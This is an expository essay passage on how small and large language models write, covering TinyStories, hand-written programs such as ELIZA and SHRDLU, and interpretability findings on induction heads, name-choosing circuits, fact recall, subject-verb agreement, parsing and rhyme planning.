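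Predicting the next word of an existing text also differs from generating a new text. In Nguyen's test, the rules always worked from a coherent story, because the test continued with the real next word even after a rule made a bad prediction. A program that writes has to continue from its bad predictions, and an n-gram program cannot detect, a few words later, that the text has changed subject.

A lower average loss on existing text doesn't guarantee better writing. Liu and colleagues mixed the predictions of their counting program with those of ordinary language models. This reduced the loss of the largest version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, from 1.54 to 1.44. But in preliminary experiments with open-ended writing, mixing in the counts sometimes made the text worse, because the counting program occasionally predicted a completely irrelevant token and the text then went off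 topic.

### Grammar comes before consistency

Some of the tasks in fluent writing need a larger model than others. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked how small a model can be and still write coherent English. Models with around 125 million weights, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely do so for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that the breadth of the training text was part of the cause, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to learn many facts along with the language.

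They therefore had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, each request included three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500, and often a feature such as a plot twist or a bad ending. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, or with a single layer, could write several paragraphs of fluent English after training on these stories.

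Some of their sample completions show where small models fail. In the first prompt, Alice comes home tired, and the text ends at "went". In the second, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog, but her mother says no, and the text ends at "so instead she asked". In the third, a girl called Jane asks Alice and Jack their names.

| Model | Alice is tired | Lily wants a pet | Jane asks for names |
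|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million weights, 8 layers | goes to bed | asks her mother for a dog | Alice says she is Daisy |
| 21 million weights, 1 layer | goes to bed, smiling | asks her mother again | Jack says he is Jane |
| 33 million weights, 4 layers | goes straight to bed | asks her father for a cat | Alice gives both names correctly |

All nine completions are grammatical. The smaller models also get right that tired people go to bed, which a table of common sequences could supply. They fail when the next words depend on what a particular character wants or is called. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, did no better on the third prompt. In its continuation, Jane answers her own question with the names Jack and Kate. These are single examples that Eldan and Li picked out, so they illustrate the order in which the skills appear more than they prove it.

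In Bushnaq's thread, someone suggested these models as a first target for a full explanation, since they can talk but are small. Another participant thought simple rules and a lot of memorised text might be enough to match their loss, and described the one-layer model as essentially word pairs, word triples and slightly more complicated variants. Nguyen's figures count against this account for TinyStories models in general, because his fixed backoff rule matched only 57% of top choices. His model was larger, however, and had twelve layers.

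One participant then generated some stories. In one from the one-layer model, a boy called Caleb was eating an onion in the garden when "Caleb appeared with a magical lake" and offered to help him find his way home. The onion later became a pepper. In another, a girl called Chloe jumped into a horn, flew through the sky and met a firework. The sentences are mostly well formed and the names persist, but the stories are inconsistent about who is present and what just happened.

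The two-layer model did better. In one story, a lazy bear invites a bird to explore the far side of a mountain, and the bird agrees if they first visit its big tree. But they go straight to the mountain, share some fruit and say goodbye. A second story, about a gingerbread fox and a gingerbread wolf, has several non sequiturs, but they are milder than the one-layer model's. A parent in the thread could imagine a small child telling stories at this level, but could not imagine any child telling the one-layer model's stories.

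Four samples are too few to establish what a second layer contributes, and the models may differ in other ways. But the samples fit the completions from Eldan and Li, where the one-layer model has far more weights than the smallest model and still mixes up the characters. This suggests that for someone writing a program by hand, producing childish but grammatical sentences is the easier part, and that keeping track of characters and events needs a separate mechanism.

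### Programs that people wrote by hand

Programmers wrote conversational programs by hand long before anyone could train one, and some of these programs did well at exactly the tasks where word counts fail. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, swapped words like *my* and *your*, and fitted the rest into a template. *I am worried about my brother* might become *How long have you been worried about your brother?* The reply sounds convincing and reuses material from the context, even names that appear nowhere in the program. But ELIZA had no facts about brothers or worry and almost no record of the conversation. It used stock phrases such as *Please go on* when it found no keyword, and it could not have told a story.

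Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, had the facts and the record. It took typed orders about a simulated table of coloured blocks, moved the blocks, and answered questions about what it had done and why. SHRDLU could work out which block the word *it* referred to because it combined a grammar with a complete list of the objects and their positions. This all depended on the blocks world being so small that Winograd could write down every fact and possible action in it. Nobody has done the same for the world of keys, aunts and locksmiths.

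Large hand-built grammars aim for broad coverage instead. Linguists have worked since the 1990s on the English Resource Grammar, a computer-readable description of English that covers a large share of the sentences in ordinary text. It has explicit rules for making *were* agree with *keys*, and programs can also use it to turn a representation of meaning into a sentence. But it typically allows many analyses of a long sentence, so its users need statistics from annotated examples to choose between them. A grammar also doesn't determine what to say. It allows *said Tim* and *said Nora* equally, and whoever supplies the meaning has to decide the plot.

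These systems are gears-level explanations of the parts they cover. Between them they handle at least a simple version of most tasks in the table, but no one has combined them into a program that writes freely about any subject. They also don't show whether a transformer does these tasks in a similar way.

A person can write rules directly into a transformer's weights. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes how a programmer spent an evening setting every weight in a small GPT-2-like model so that it continues the sequence *aabaabaab*. The model's vocabulary has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and it takes up to five tokens as input. Its residual stream is eight numbers wide: five mark the position, two mark the token, and one is scratch space. It has one attention head and no MLP layer.

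The queries and keys make each position split its attention evenly between itself and the position before it. The value is 1 for an *a* and −1 for a *b*, so the head's output is the average of the last two tokens:

- after *aa*, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the next token should be *b*;
- after *ab* or *ba*, the two halves cancel to 0, and the next token should be *a*.

The last step turns these numbers into scores for the two tokens. Every weight has a reason, so if someone erased the −1, a reader could work out that it must be −1 for the halves to cancel.

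This shows that a transformer's weights are not inherently unreadable. But the sequence is trivial, and a 3-gram table with three rows (*aa* gives *b*, *ab* gives *a*, *ba* gives *a*) continues it just as well. The handmade model has about 340 weights, most of them zero. The programmer ruled out fluent English because it would need at least a few million. Even a person who already knew what every weight should be would need about 20 years to fill in the smallest TinyStories model in the table above, at 340 weights an evening.

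## How does a trained model copy, recall and continue patterns?

Training sets a model's weights without recording what they are for, so researchers have had to work that out from the finished model. They have made the most progress in explaining how models continue common sequences, copy earlier words, choose between names and supply facts, all of which the paragraph about Nora and Tim also requires. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2023 and covers models that were small even then.

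### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with the simplest transformers they could train, which had no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention heads. A model with no layers looks up the embedding of the current token and multiplies it by the output rows. Doing this in advance for every token gives a table of scores for word pairs. In the toy model from the first section, the row for *cat* gives −1 to *the* and *cat* and 1 to *sat* and the full stop. The softmax turns each −1 into 6% and each 1 into 44%. Models with more layers still have this direct path, which often seems to cover pairs that no general rule would predict, such as *Obama* after *Barack*.

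An attention head adds two more tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. The other gives the effect that attending to a token has on the score of every possible next token. In the toy, the head at *cat* puts 80% of its attention on *the* and 20% on *cat* itself, so the scores before the MLP layer are a sum of three parts:

| Part | *the* | *cat* | *sat* | full stop |
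|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from *cat* | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% of the effect of *the* | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 20% of the effect of *cat* | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | −2.0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

These totals are the scores that gave *sat* its 76% after the attention step. Elhage and colleagues call a pattern like *the … cat → sat* a skip-trigram: an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose score changes. The first two can be any distance apart. One of their models had learned *Israel … K → nes*, which forms the start of *Knesset*, the name of Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams deal with the way tokenizers split words. Tokenizers often store *Ralph* with a space before it as one token but split *Ralph* without the space into *R* and *alph*. A head at *R* attends back to the complete name and raises the score of *alph*. By one summary measure,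 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied earlier tokens.

The tables also explain some strange errors. A head that raises the scores for *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay* must also raise those for *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind*, an error that a table of counted word triples wouldn't make. The current word, *in* or *at*, affects how strongly the head attends to *keep*, but the head raises the scores of the same next words either way, so it can't record that *mind* goes with *in*.

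With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of these tables has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the algorithm of a one-layer model is no longer a mystery, although the model contains far too much for anyone to keep in their head. That was slightly too optimistic. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so attending more to one token leaves less attention for the others. This lets a model combine earlier tokens in ways that no list of skip-trigrams can reproduce.

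Suppose the only texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which skip-trigrams from A, B, C and D favour T over F. The first and last texts require $a + c > 0$ and $b + d > 0$, so $a + b + c + d$ must be positive. The middle two require $a + d < 0$ and $b + c < 0$, so the same sum must also be negative, which is impossible. Adding a constant preference at Q for T or F doesn't help, since it would shift both sums equally. But a transformer with one layer and two heads can solve the problem. The first head attends to B if there is a B and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes T for C or F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, but writes F for C or T for D.

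A programmer could use the description to write a one-layer model of this kind as a set of table lookups with a softmax for each head. The program would match the model exactly, and every table would have a stated meaning. But the tables would be much larger than the weights they came from, so the program would not meet the requirement that an explanation be shorter than the model. Models of this kind also lack the MLP layers that hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer.

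### Repeating what came next last time

A second layer lets a model go beyond table lookup. In the text *Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs*, with each word treated as one token, the obvious next token is *Dursley*. Two heads in different layers together let the model predict it, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position before and copies that token into the stream, so each position now holds a record of what preceded it. The second is an induction head, in a later layer. Its query at the last position is the current token, *Mrs*, and its keys are the records that the first head wrote:

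| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Matches *Mrs*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Mrs* | none | no |
| 2 | *Dursley* | *Mrs* | yes |
| 3 | *smiled* | *Dursley* | no |
| 4 | full stop | *smiled* | no |
| 5 | *Mrs* | full stop | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2, copies the token there and raises the score of *Dursley*. In an idealised version, the attention that the current position $i$ pays to position $j$ is

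$$a_j = \frac{\exp(\beta\,[t_{j-1} = t_i])}{\sum_s \exp(\beta\,[t_{s-1} = t_i])}$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, the square brackets equal 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the head distinguishes the two. If $\beta$ is 5, the head puts 97% of its attention on position 2. A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at position 2 contains only *Dursley* and nothing about the word before.

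In the paragraph about Paris, induction solves only part of the problem of repeating *Velk*. If a tokenizer splits the name into *Vel* and *k*, an induction head can supply *k* after *Vel*, but it can't supply *Vel*, because that token follows *Nora* the first time and an opening quotation mark the second.

Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are useless. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. The weights also had the structure that matching and copying require. But a bug in their software had hidden some connections between heads. Their later correction showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. These heads can match more than one preceding token, so the table above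 shows the minimal version of the mechanism.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then tried to measure how much these heads matter. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models of very different sizes, this difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 in a short period after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the actual 500th token, on average, about one and a half times as much probability as the actual 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed them, and their in-context learning didn't improve much.

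Two things happening at once could have a common cause, so they changed the architecture. They mixed each key with the key from the position before,

$$k'_j = \alpha k_j + (1 - \alpha)\, k_{j-1},$$

which gives a single layer the information that it otherwise needs a previous-token head to supply. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models without MLP layers eliminated almost all of it.

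The mechanism should also make models wrongly repeat an earlier pattern when the text departs from it. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, *Mrs* is followed by *Dursley* twice before *Mrs Potter* appears. While induction heads were forming, models got worse at predicting *Potter* there, because they predicted the first piece of *Dursley* again. They got better at completing *Dursleys*, which occurs several times.

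The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and relied on the curves looking the same. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copy random sequences and also do more abstract things. At each word of a French or German translation, one of these heads attends to the word in the earlier English sentence whose meaning comes next. Another works on lines such as *June lion: 0* and *blue pear: 3*, where the number depends on whether the line names a month or a colour, and an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. This looks like induction that matches similar items instead of identical ones, but Olsson and colleagues couldn't say how the earlier layers compute the similarity.

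They also saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Both mechanisms give the same answers, like Wentworth's boxes with three and five gears. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies how training produces induction heads and reports that they emerge more slowly when the context is longer. This doesn't settle how much they contribute in large models.

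A programmer can write the exact version in a few lines:

```python
def induction_scores(tokens):
    scores = {}
    for j in range(1, len(tokens)):
        if tokens[j - 1] == tokens[-1]:
            scores[tokens[j]] = scores.get(tokens[j], 0) + 1
    return scores
```

This works for any name, including names the programmer has never heard of. For the abstract version, the programmer would have to replace `==` with a test for similar meaning or function, and nobody has written down that test.

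### Choosing between two names

Induction can't produce the right word after *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The earlier *to* was followed by *the*, which doesn't help, and both names are available to copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the smallest GPT-2 picks *Mary*. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the scores was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

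They worked backwards from the output, using a technique called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced what one head sends to a particular later part of the model with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the gap between the two scores shrank, the connection mattered. They then looked for the heads that influence that head, and so on. This led to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes:

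| Heads | Active at | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | mostly the second *John* | record that *John* has occurred before, and where |
| 4 S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | *to* | fetch this record and turn attention away from *John* |
| 3 name movers | *to* | attend to *Mary* and raise its score |
| 2 negative name movers | *to* | lower the scores of names they attend to |
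| 8 backup name movers | *to* | raise the score of *Mary* if the name movers are off |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. The S-inhibition heads pass along both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. So part of the circuit works with pointers, like a program that passes the address of an item instead of the item itself. The circuit's induction heads also have an unusual role, since they signal a repetition and its location instead of predicting the next token.

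To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour, though it contains only 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position. They also used the circuit to construct passages that should confuse the model. In one three-sentence example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Both names occur twice in such passages, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the middle sentence repeated *John* instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

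The circuit is a less complete explanation than the 87% suggests, because the MLP layers were running normally throughout. The model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is switched off, and the circuit doesn't explain what those layers contribute. A smaller circuit without the backup heads and negative name movers matched the model about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is the right one.

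Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. When they switched off the three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. This led them to a harder test of the circuit. If a circuit includes everything that the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. This was roughly true when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two gaps differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the intact model's gap. The model evidently has ways of finding the name that aren't in the circuit.

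The model's behavior is messier than the three-step rule. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the same GPT-2 gets 79.7% of such prompts right. This probably doesn't contradict the 99.3%, which only requires the model to give *Mary* a higher probability than *John*. The model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so a word other than either name can still rank first. In a preliminary look at the next larger GPT-2, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of them attended to neither name.

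A programmer could easily write the rule, and it would even predict *said Nora* correctly in the paragraph about Paris, where *Tim* has occurred twice by then and *Nora* once. But the program would contain no information about who forgot the keys, and if *Nora* were mentioned once more, it would give no answer. Nobody could write GPT-2's version from the published description, because the MLP layers' role is still missing from it.

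### Looking up facts

No amount of copying produces *Eiffel* in a text that has mentioned only Paris. The fact has to be in the weights, and the most common account places it in the MLP layers. Such a layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the stream at one position and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero or something close to it. Each unit $i$ compares the stream with a pattern $k_i$, and if the match is strong enough to overcome the threshold $b_i$, it adds the list $v_i$ to the stream. This is how a store of facts might work, with $k_i$ as the label on a drawer and $v_i$ as its contents.

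For example, suppose an attention head has copied *Michael* to the position of *Jordan*, so that the stream there has a 1 for each name. A unit that sums these values and subtracts 1.5 gets 0.5 and can add "basketball" to the stream. For *Michael* with another surname, or *Jordan* with another first name, it gets −0.5 and adds nothing.

Researchers tested the account by editing facts. A method called ROME first locates a fact by causal tracing: it garbles the subject of a sentence, then restores the model's activations one place at a time until the right answer returns. It then changes the weights of an MLP layer at that place. But according to Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, later experiments changed facts by editing weights outside the places that tracing had identified, and many edits had incomplete or unintended effects. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model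 stored the fact, because the edit might only add a stronger signal that overrides the old one.

Attention heads do more than move names. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that they typically extract the requested attribute from the stream, and that their weights often encode which attribute belongs to which subject. MLP layers are therefore not the only store of facts.

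The most determined attempt to open the drawers came from a team at Google DeepMind. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and gave a model with 2.8 billion weights prompts such as *Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of*. They could follow the broad outline:

1. Early attention heads bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
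2. Several early MLP layers turn the combined name into a representation of the person, in which the sport is a simple direction.
3. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of the right word.

The researchers wanted to explain the second step. They isolated five MLP layers that, given only the summed tokens of a name, produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. Although this part of the model is small and its job is clear, they couldn't work out how it does that job. No single unit or layer held the fact about a given athlete. The layers depended on one another, so they weren't repeating the same lookup, and the intermediate values had no meaning that anyone could identify.

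The attempt may have failed partly because these layers have little interpretable structure to find. Many names share their parts, like Adam Smith, Adam Driver and Will Smith, so the model can't attach facts to single tokens. Knowing which sport 1,499 athletes play also doesn't tell you which sport the 1,500th plays. The steps of an addition algorithm make sense because sums follow rules, but a network that memorises arbitrary pairs could encode the names in almost any way that keeps them distinct. Nanda and colleagues recommended treating these layers as a black box, much like the embedding table, and studying how later layers use their output. They also took their failure as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model.

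This matters less for Bushnaq's purposes than it might seem. A programmer can replace the five layers with a table of 1,500 names and sports, and the result would be easier to understand and more accurate. The rows of the table would fail Valentine's third test, but so would any list of arbitrary facts. The replacement does lose faithfulness, because the table matches the layers' output but doesn't describe their intermediate values.

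### From Dallas to Austin

Some answers require two facts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, completes *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is* with *Austin*. Their tools replace parts of the model with many features that are easier to read.

In the trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word *capital* activates features that raise the scores of capital cities' names. Together, these and the Texas features activate features that raise the score of *Austin*. The researchers checked the middle step by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model output *Sacramento*. A model that had only memorised *Austin* as the response to *Dallas* and *capital* would not be expected to do this. But the trace also contains a direct connection from Dallas to *Austin* that bypasses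 the Texas features, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a memorised association.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in their survey of the field, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that this kind of mixture is normal. In their account, memorised passages, n-gram statistics and shallow rules of thumb exist alongside more general mechanisms in the same model, and which of these produces the output can differ between tasks.

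The two-step route is easy to write as `capital_of[state_of["Dallas"]]`, using two tables of facts that anyone could compile. Translating the English sentence into that line of code is harder. A program would need to recognise that the question calls for a state and then a capital, and work out the equivalent steps for questions about composers, rivers or cousins. The trace shows which features were active for one question about Dallas, but not the general rule for connecting them. If the program also included the shortcut, word-pair statistics and induction, it would need to decide how much each should count when they disagree. In the transformer, they all add to the same scores, in proportions that training has set separately for every case.

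## How does a trained model keep text grammatical and on course?

To choose *were* in *The keys that Tim had promised to bring were in his other coat*, a model has to find the subject, *keys*, which is separated from the verb by the clause about Tim. It can't copy *were* from earlier in the sentence, because the word hasn't occurred yet, and no stored fact decides between *was* and *were*. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) points out that a model that misjudges where such a clause ends will often choose the wrong form, because a verb inside the clause agrees with the clause's own subject (*Tim had*).

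### From the subject to the verb

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. They gave it pairs of openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as *The teacher* and *The teachers*, and measured how much more probable it made one verb form than the other. They then split the model's activations into features and estimated how much each feature contributed to that difference.

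Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 features and other nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, as long as the earliest layers were left intact. It took about 1,500 nodes to account for half of the performance when single numbers in the activations were used instead of features.

For sentences like *The athlete that the managers like*, where the next verb must agree with *athlete*, researchers examined a small circuit of 86 nodes by hand. One pathway detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and raises the scores of all matching verb forms. The other also detects this, then uses features that detect the boundary of the clause to move the information to the end of the clause, where the model must predict the verb. The algorithm is sensible, but the 86 nodes account for only 21% of the model's performance, and some of them are error terms, which represent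 whatever the features failed to capture.

A larger model turned out to have a more compact circuit. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reduced agreement in Pythia-1b, which has a billion weights, to one attention head and 18 units in the MLP layers. In *The keys to the cabinet*, the circuit works like this:

1. At *keys*, ten units strengthen the record that the noun is plural. They are highly active for plural nouns, and about as active for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns at all.
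2. An attention head in layer 13 copies this record to *cabinet*, the last token before the verb.
3. Eight units in the last two layers turn the record into scores for *is* and *are*. Some of them push towards the wrong verb.

The test of the circuit used the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. A value of 3.48 means the right verb is about 32 times as likely.

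| Sentence and intervention | Preference for the verb that fits the original |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | +3.48 |
| Original, with the circuit set to its average activity | +0.76 |
| Original, with the circuit's activity copied from the other sentence | −2.29 |
| Other sentence (singular and plural swapped) | −3.48 |

Copying the circuit's activity therefore has 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The figure was 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, but the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. The information the head transfers is very simple, since a single direction in its output carries nearly all of its effect.

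This is among the clearest explanations of any grammatical ability in a language model, but it leaves out the harder part of the problem, which is how the head is directed to *keys* instead of *cabinet*. The paired sentences differ only in number, so the test identifies the parts of the model that carry the number. Whatever directs the head to the right noun works the same way in both sentences, so the test reveals little about it. Yao and colleagues also left out the first MLP layer, because the model breaks down without it, and they suspect that this layer creates the plural record.

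The circuit also changed during training. Pythia-1b handled 99% of the test pairs correctly after 2,000 training steps, less than 2% of its training. At that point, two heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number. The head in layer 13 took over later, but the model's behaviour changed little. None of ten smaller models had the same three leading heads early and late in training. So even a correct account of how a model does agreement might apply only to that model at that point in its training.

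Once the subject is known, a programmer could write the rule for subject-verb agreement in one line, and it would work equally well for every verb. Trained models are less consistent. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites error rates above 30% for rare verbs in grammatical but meaningless sentences, and more errors as the subject and verb get further apart. These figures come from older models, but they suggest that those models had learned a mix of a general rule and patterns specific to particular words.

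### Grouping words into phrases

To find the subject in general, a program has to group words into phrases. The usual tool is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rules that say what each symbol can turn into, and how often. The following tiny grammar treats *the key*, *the cabinets* and *the drawers* as one word each:

| Symbol | Can become | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Singular *is* | 1/2 |
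| | Plural *are* | 1/2 |
| Singular | *the key* | 1/2 |
| | Singular *to* Plural | 1/2 |
| Plural | *the cabinets* | 1/4 |
| | *the drawers* | 1/4 |
| | Plural *and* Plural | 3/8 |
| | Singular *and* Plural | 1/8 |

Suppose the text so far is *the key to the cabinets and the drawers*, and a verb comes next. If one key opens both the cabinets and the drawers, the verb is *is*. If the text is about a key and, separately, some drawers, it is *are*. To weigh the two readings, a program works out how likely each symbol is to produce each stretch of words, starting with the shortest:

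| Words | As Singular | As Plural |
|---|---|---|
| *the key* | 1/2 | 0 |
| *the cabinets* | 0 | 1/4 |
| *the drawers* | 0 | 1/4 |
| *the key to the cabinets* | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 0 |
| *the cabinets and the drawers* | 0 | 3/8 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/128 |
| all of it | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/128 = 3/512 | 1/8 × 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/512 |

The singular reading is three times as likely as the plural, so *is* gets 75% and *are* gets 25%. A prediction based only on the last word or the nearest noun would not have produced this result.

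This method is an example of dynamic programming: it solves each small problem once and builds the larger ones from the stored results. A long sentence can have an astronomical number of possible trees, but the number of stretches of words only grows with the square of its length. If every rule has two parts, and $M_A(i,j)$ is the probability that symbol $A$ produces the words after position $i$ up to position $j$, the table follows from

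$$M_A(i,j) = \sum_{A \to BC} p(A \to BC) \sum_{k} M_B(i,k)\, M_C(k,j)$$

Filling in this table is the inside pass. An outside pass then works down the tree from the top, calculating how well each phrase fits the rest of the sentence. If the next word is *are*, for example, *the cabinets and the drawers* is no longer a phrase in this sentence, although it is a good phrase by itself. To predict a missing word, the program runs the outside pass down to the empty slot. Together the two passes form the inside-outside algorithm, which gives the best possible predictions when a known grammar produced the text.

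### Do transformers learn to do this?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on artificial grammars that are much harder than English. The strings use only three different symbols, are often hundreds of symbols long, and look like random digits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person might need scratch paper and half an hour to check one, even with the rules at hand. After training on 4.9 billion symbols, the models could usually take the first 50 symbols of a new string and complete it without breaking a rule.

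They then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. The training strings contained no information about phrases, yet on the hardest grammar a probe identified the type of phrase a symbol belonged to with 86% to 100% accuracy, depending on the level of the tree, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained model. This information was at the last symbol of each phrase. Attention also tended to go from the end of one phrase to the end of a neighbouring one, which is where a program would look up $M_B(i,k)$ to combine it with $M_C(k,j)$.

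Allen-Zhu and Li consider this strong evidence for something like dynamic programming, though they can't tell which version, because a dynamic programming table can be filled in exponentially many orders. One of their own results weakens the case. They also trained a variant whose attention depends only on the distance between two symbols, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. Its predictions for the hardest grammar were closer to the true probabilities than the standard model's, with an average divergence of 0.0009 against 0.0046. The best variant, which could use both distance and content, reached 0.0004. Attending selectively to the ends of phrases therefore seems to help, but a model can come close to the true probabilities without it.

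*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies the order in which a model learns these steps and where in the network they happen. The strings have up to 27 symbols, and the model has to predict only the last one. Each symbol in the grammar turns into two or three others, so the end of a string is ambiguous. The last three symbols might be one phrase, or a two-symbol phrase preceded by the end of another phrase.

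Parley generated the rules at random from a known recipe, so he could calculate the expected loss of a model that uses only the last few symbols. The loss should be about ln 2 + ¾ ln 2 = 1.21 if the model can't tell the two cases apart, and ln 2 = 0.69 if it can. The models' loss first levelled off near the higher value, then near the lower one, and then dropped further as the models learned the upper levels of the tree. At each stage, probes became able to detect the phrase that the model needed to make progress.

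In the fully trained models, which had six or twelve layers, the largest phrases could be decoded with probes by about the middle layer. The second half of the network gradually improved the prediction of the last symbol. The inside-outside algorithm would require this order. When all the training strings had trees of the same shape, so the grouping was never ambiguous, this division between the two halves disappeared, and a three-layer model solved one level of the tree per layer.

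These experiments show that ordinary training can produce something resembling a parser, but it's much less clear that training on English does. Allen-Zhu and Li chose artificial grammars because English was too easy. A grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists parsed by hand, gives sentences of 28 tokens on average with little local ambiguity, and a transformer with about 100,000 weights can learn it. Training puts little pressure on a model to build the full table when shortcuts are enough. People also use meaning to choose between groupings, such as their knowledge that one key might open both the cabinets and the drawers, and none of the artificial grammars includes such knowledge.

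Models trained only on correct strings from the artificial grammars often failed to recover from errors, a weakness that also matters for writing. When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced about 15% of the symbols in an opening, such a model produced a valid continuation about 30% of the time. Adding strings with errors to the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error, if the model kept to its most likely choices. With ordinary random sampling, the models trained on errors continued correct openings correctly and faulty ones with more mistakes. They had evidently learned to distinguish correct text from faulty text and to continue each in the same way.

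### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Grammar restricts the next word, but a writer sometimes also needs to know how the sentence will end. The Anthropic researchers who traced how a model gets from Dallas to Austin also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*. The model's second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. They also influenced the word *like*, which sets up the comparison. The researchers had expected the model to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

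The researchers then suppressed these two features and added one for *green*, which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token, and the line's last word changed only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For instance, a line about moonlight that ended with *the peaceful night* became one about a green meadow. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed these features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

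Open models have given mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran each model on two couplets with different rhymes and copied its activations at one token and layer from one run to the other. If the second line then took on the other rhyme, the model must have been using information from that place. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, copying the line break's activations at layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. In earlier layers, the model used information from the word to be rhymed with, and five attention heads around layers 28 to 30 passed on most of that information.

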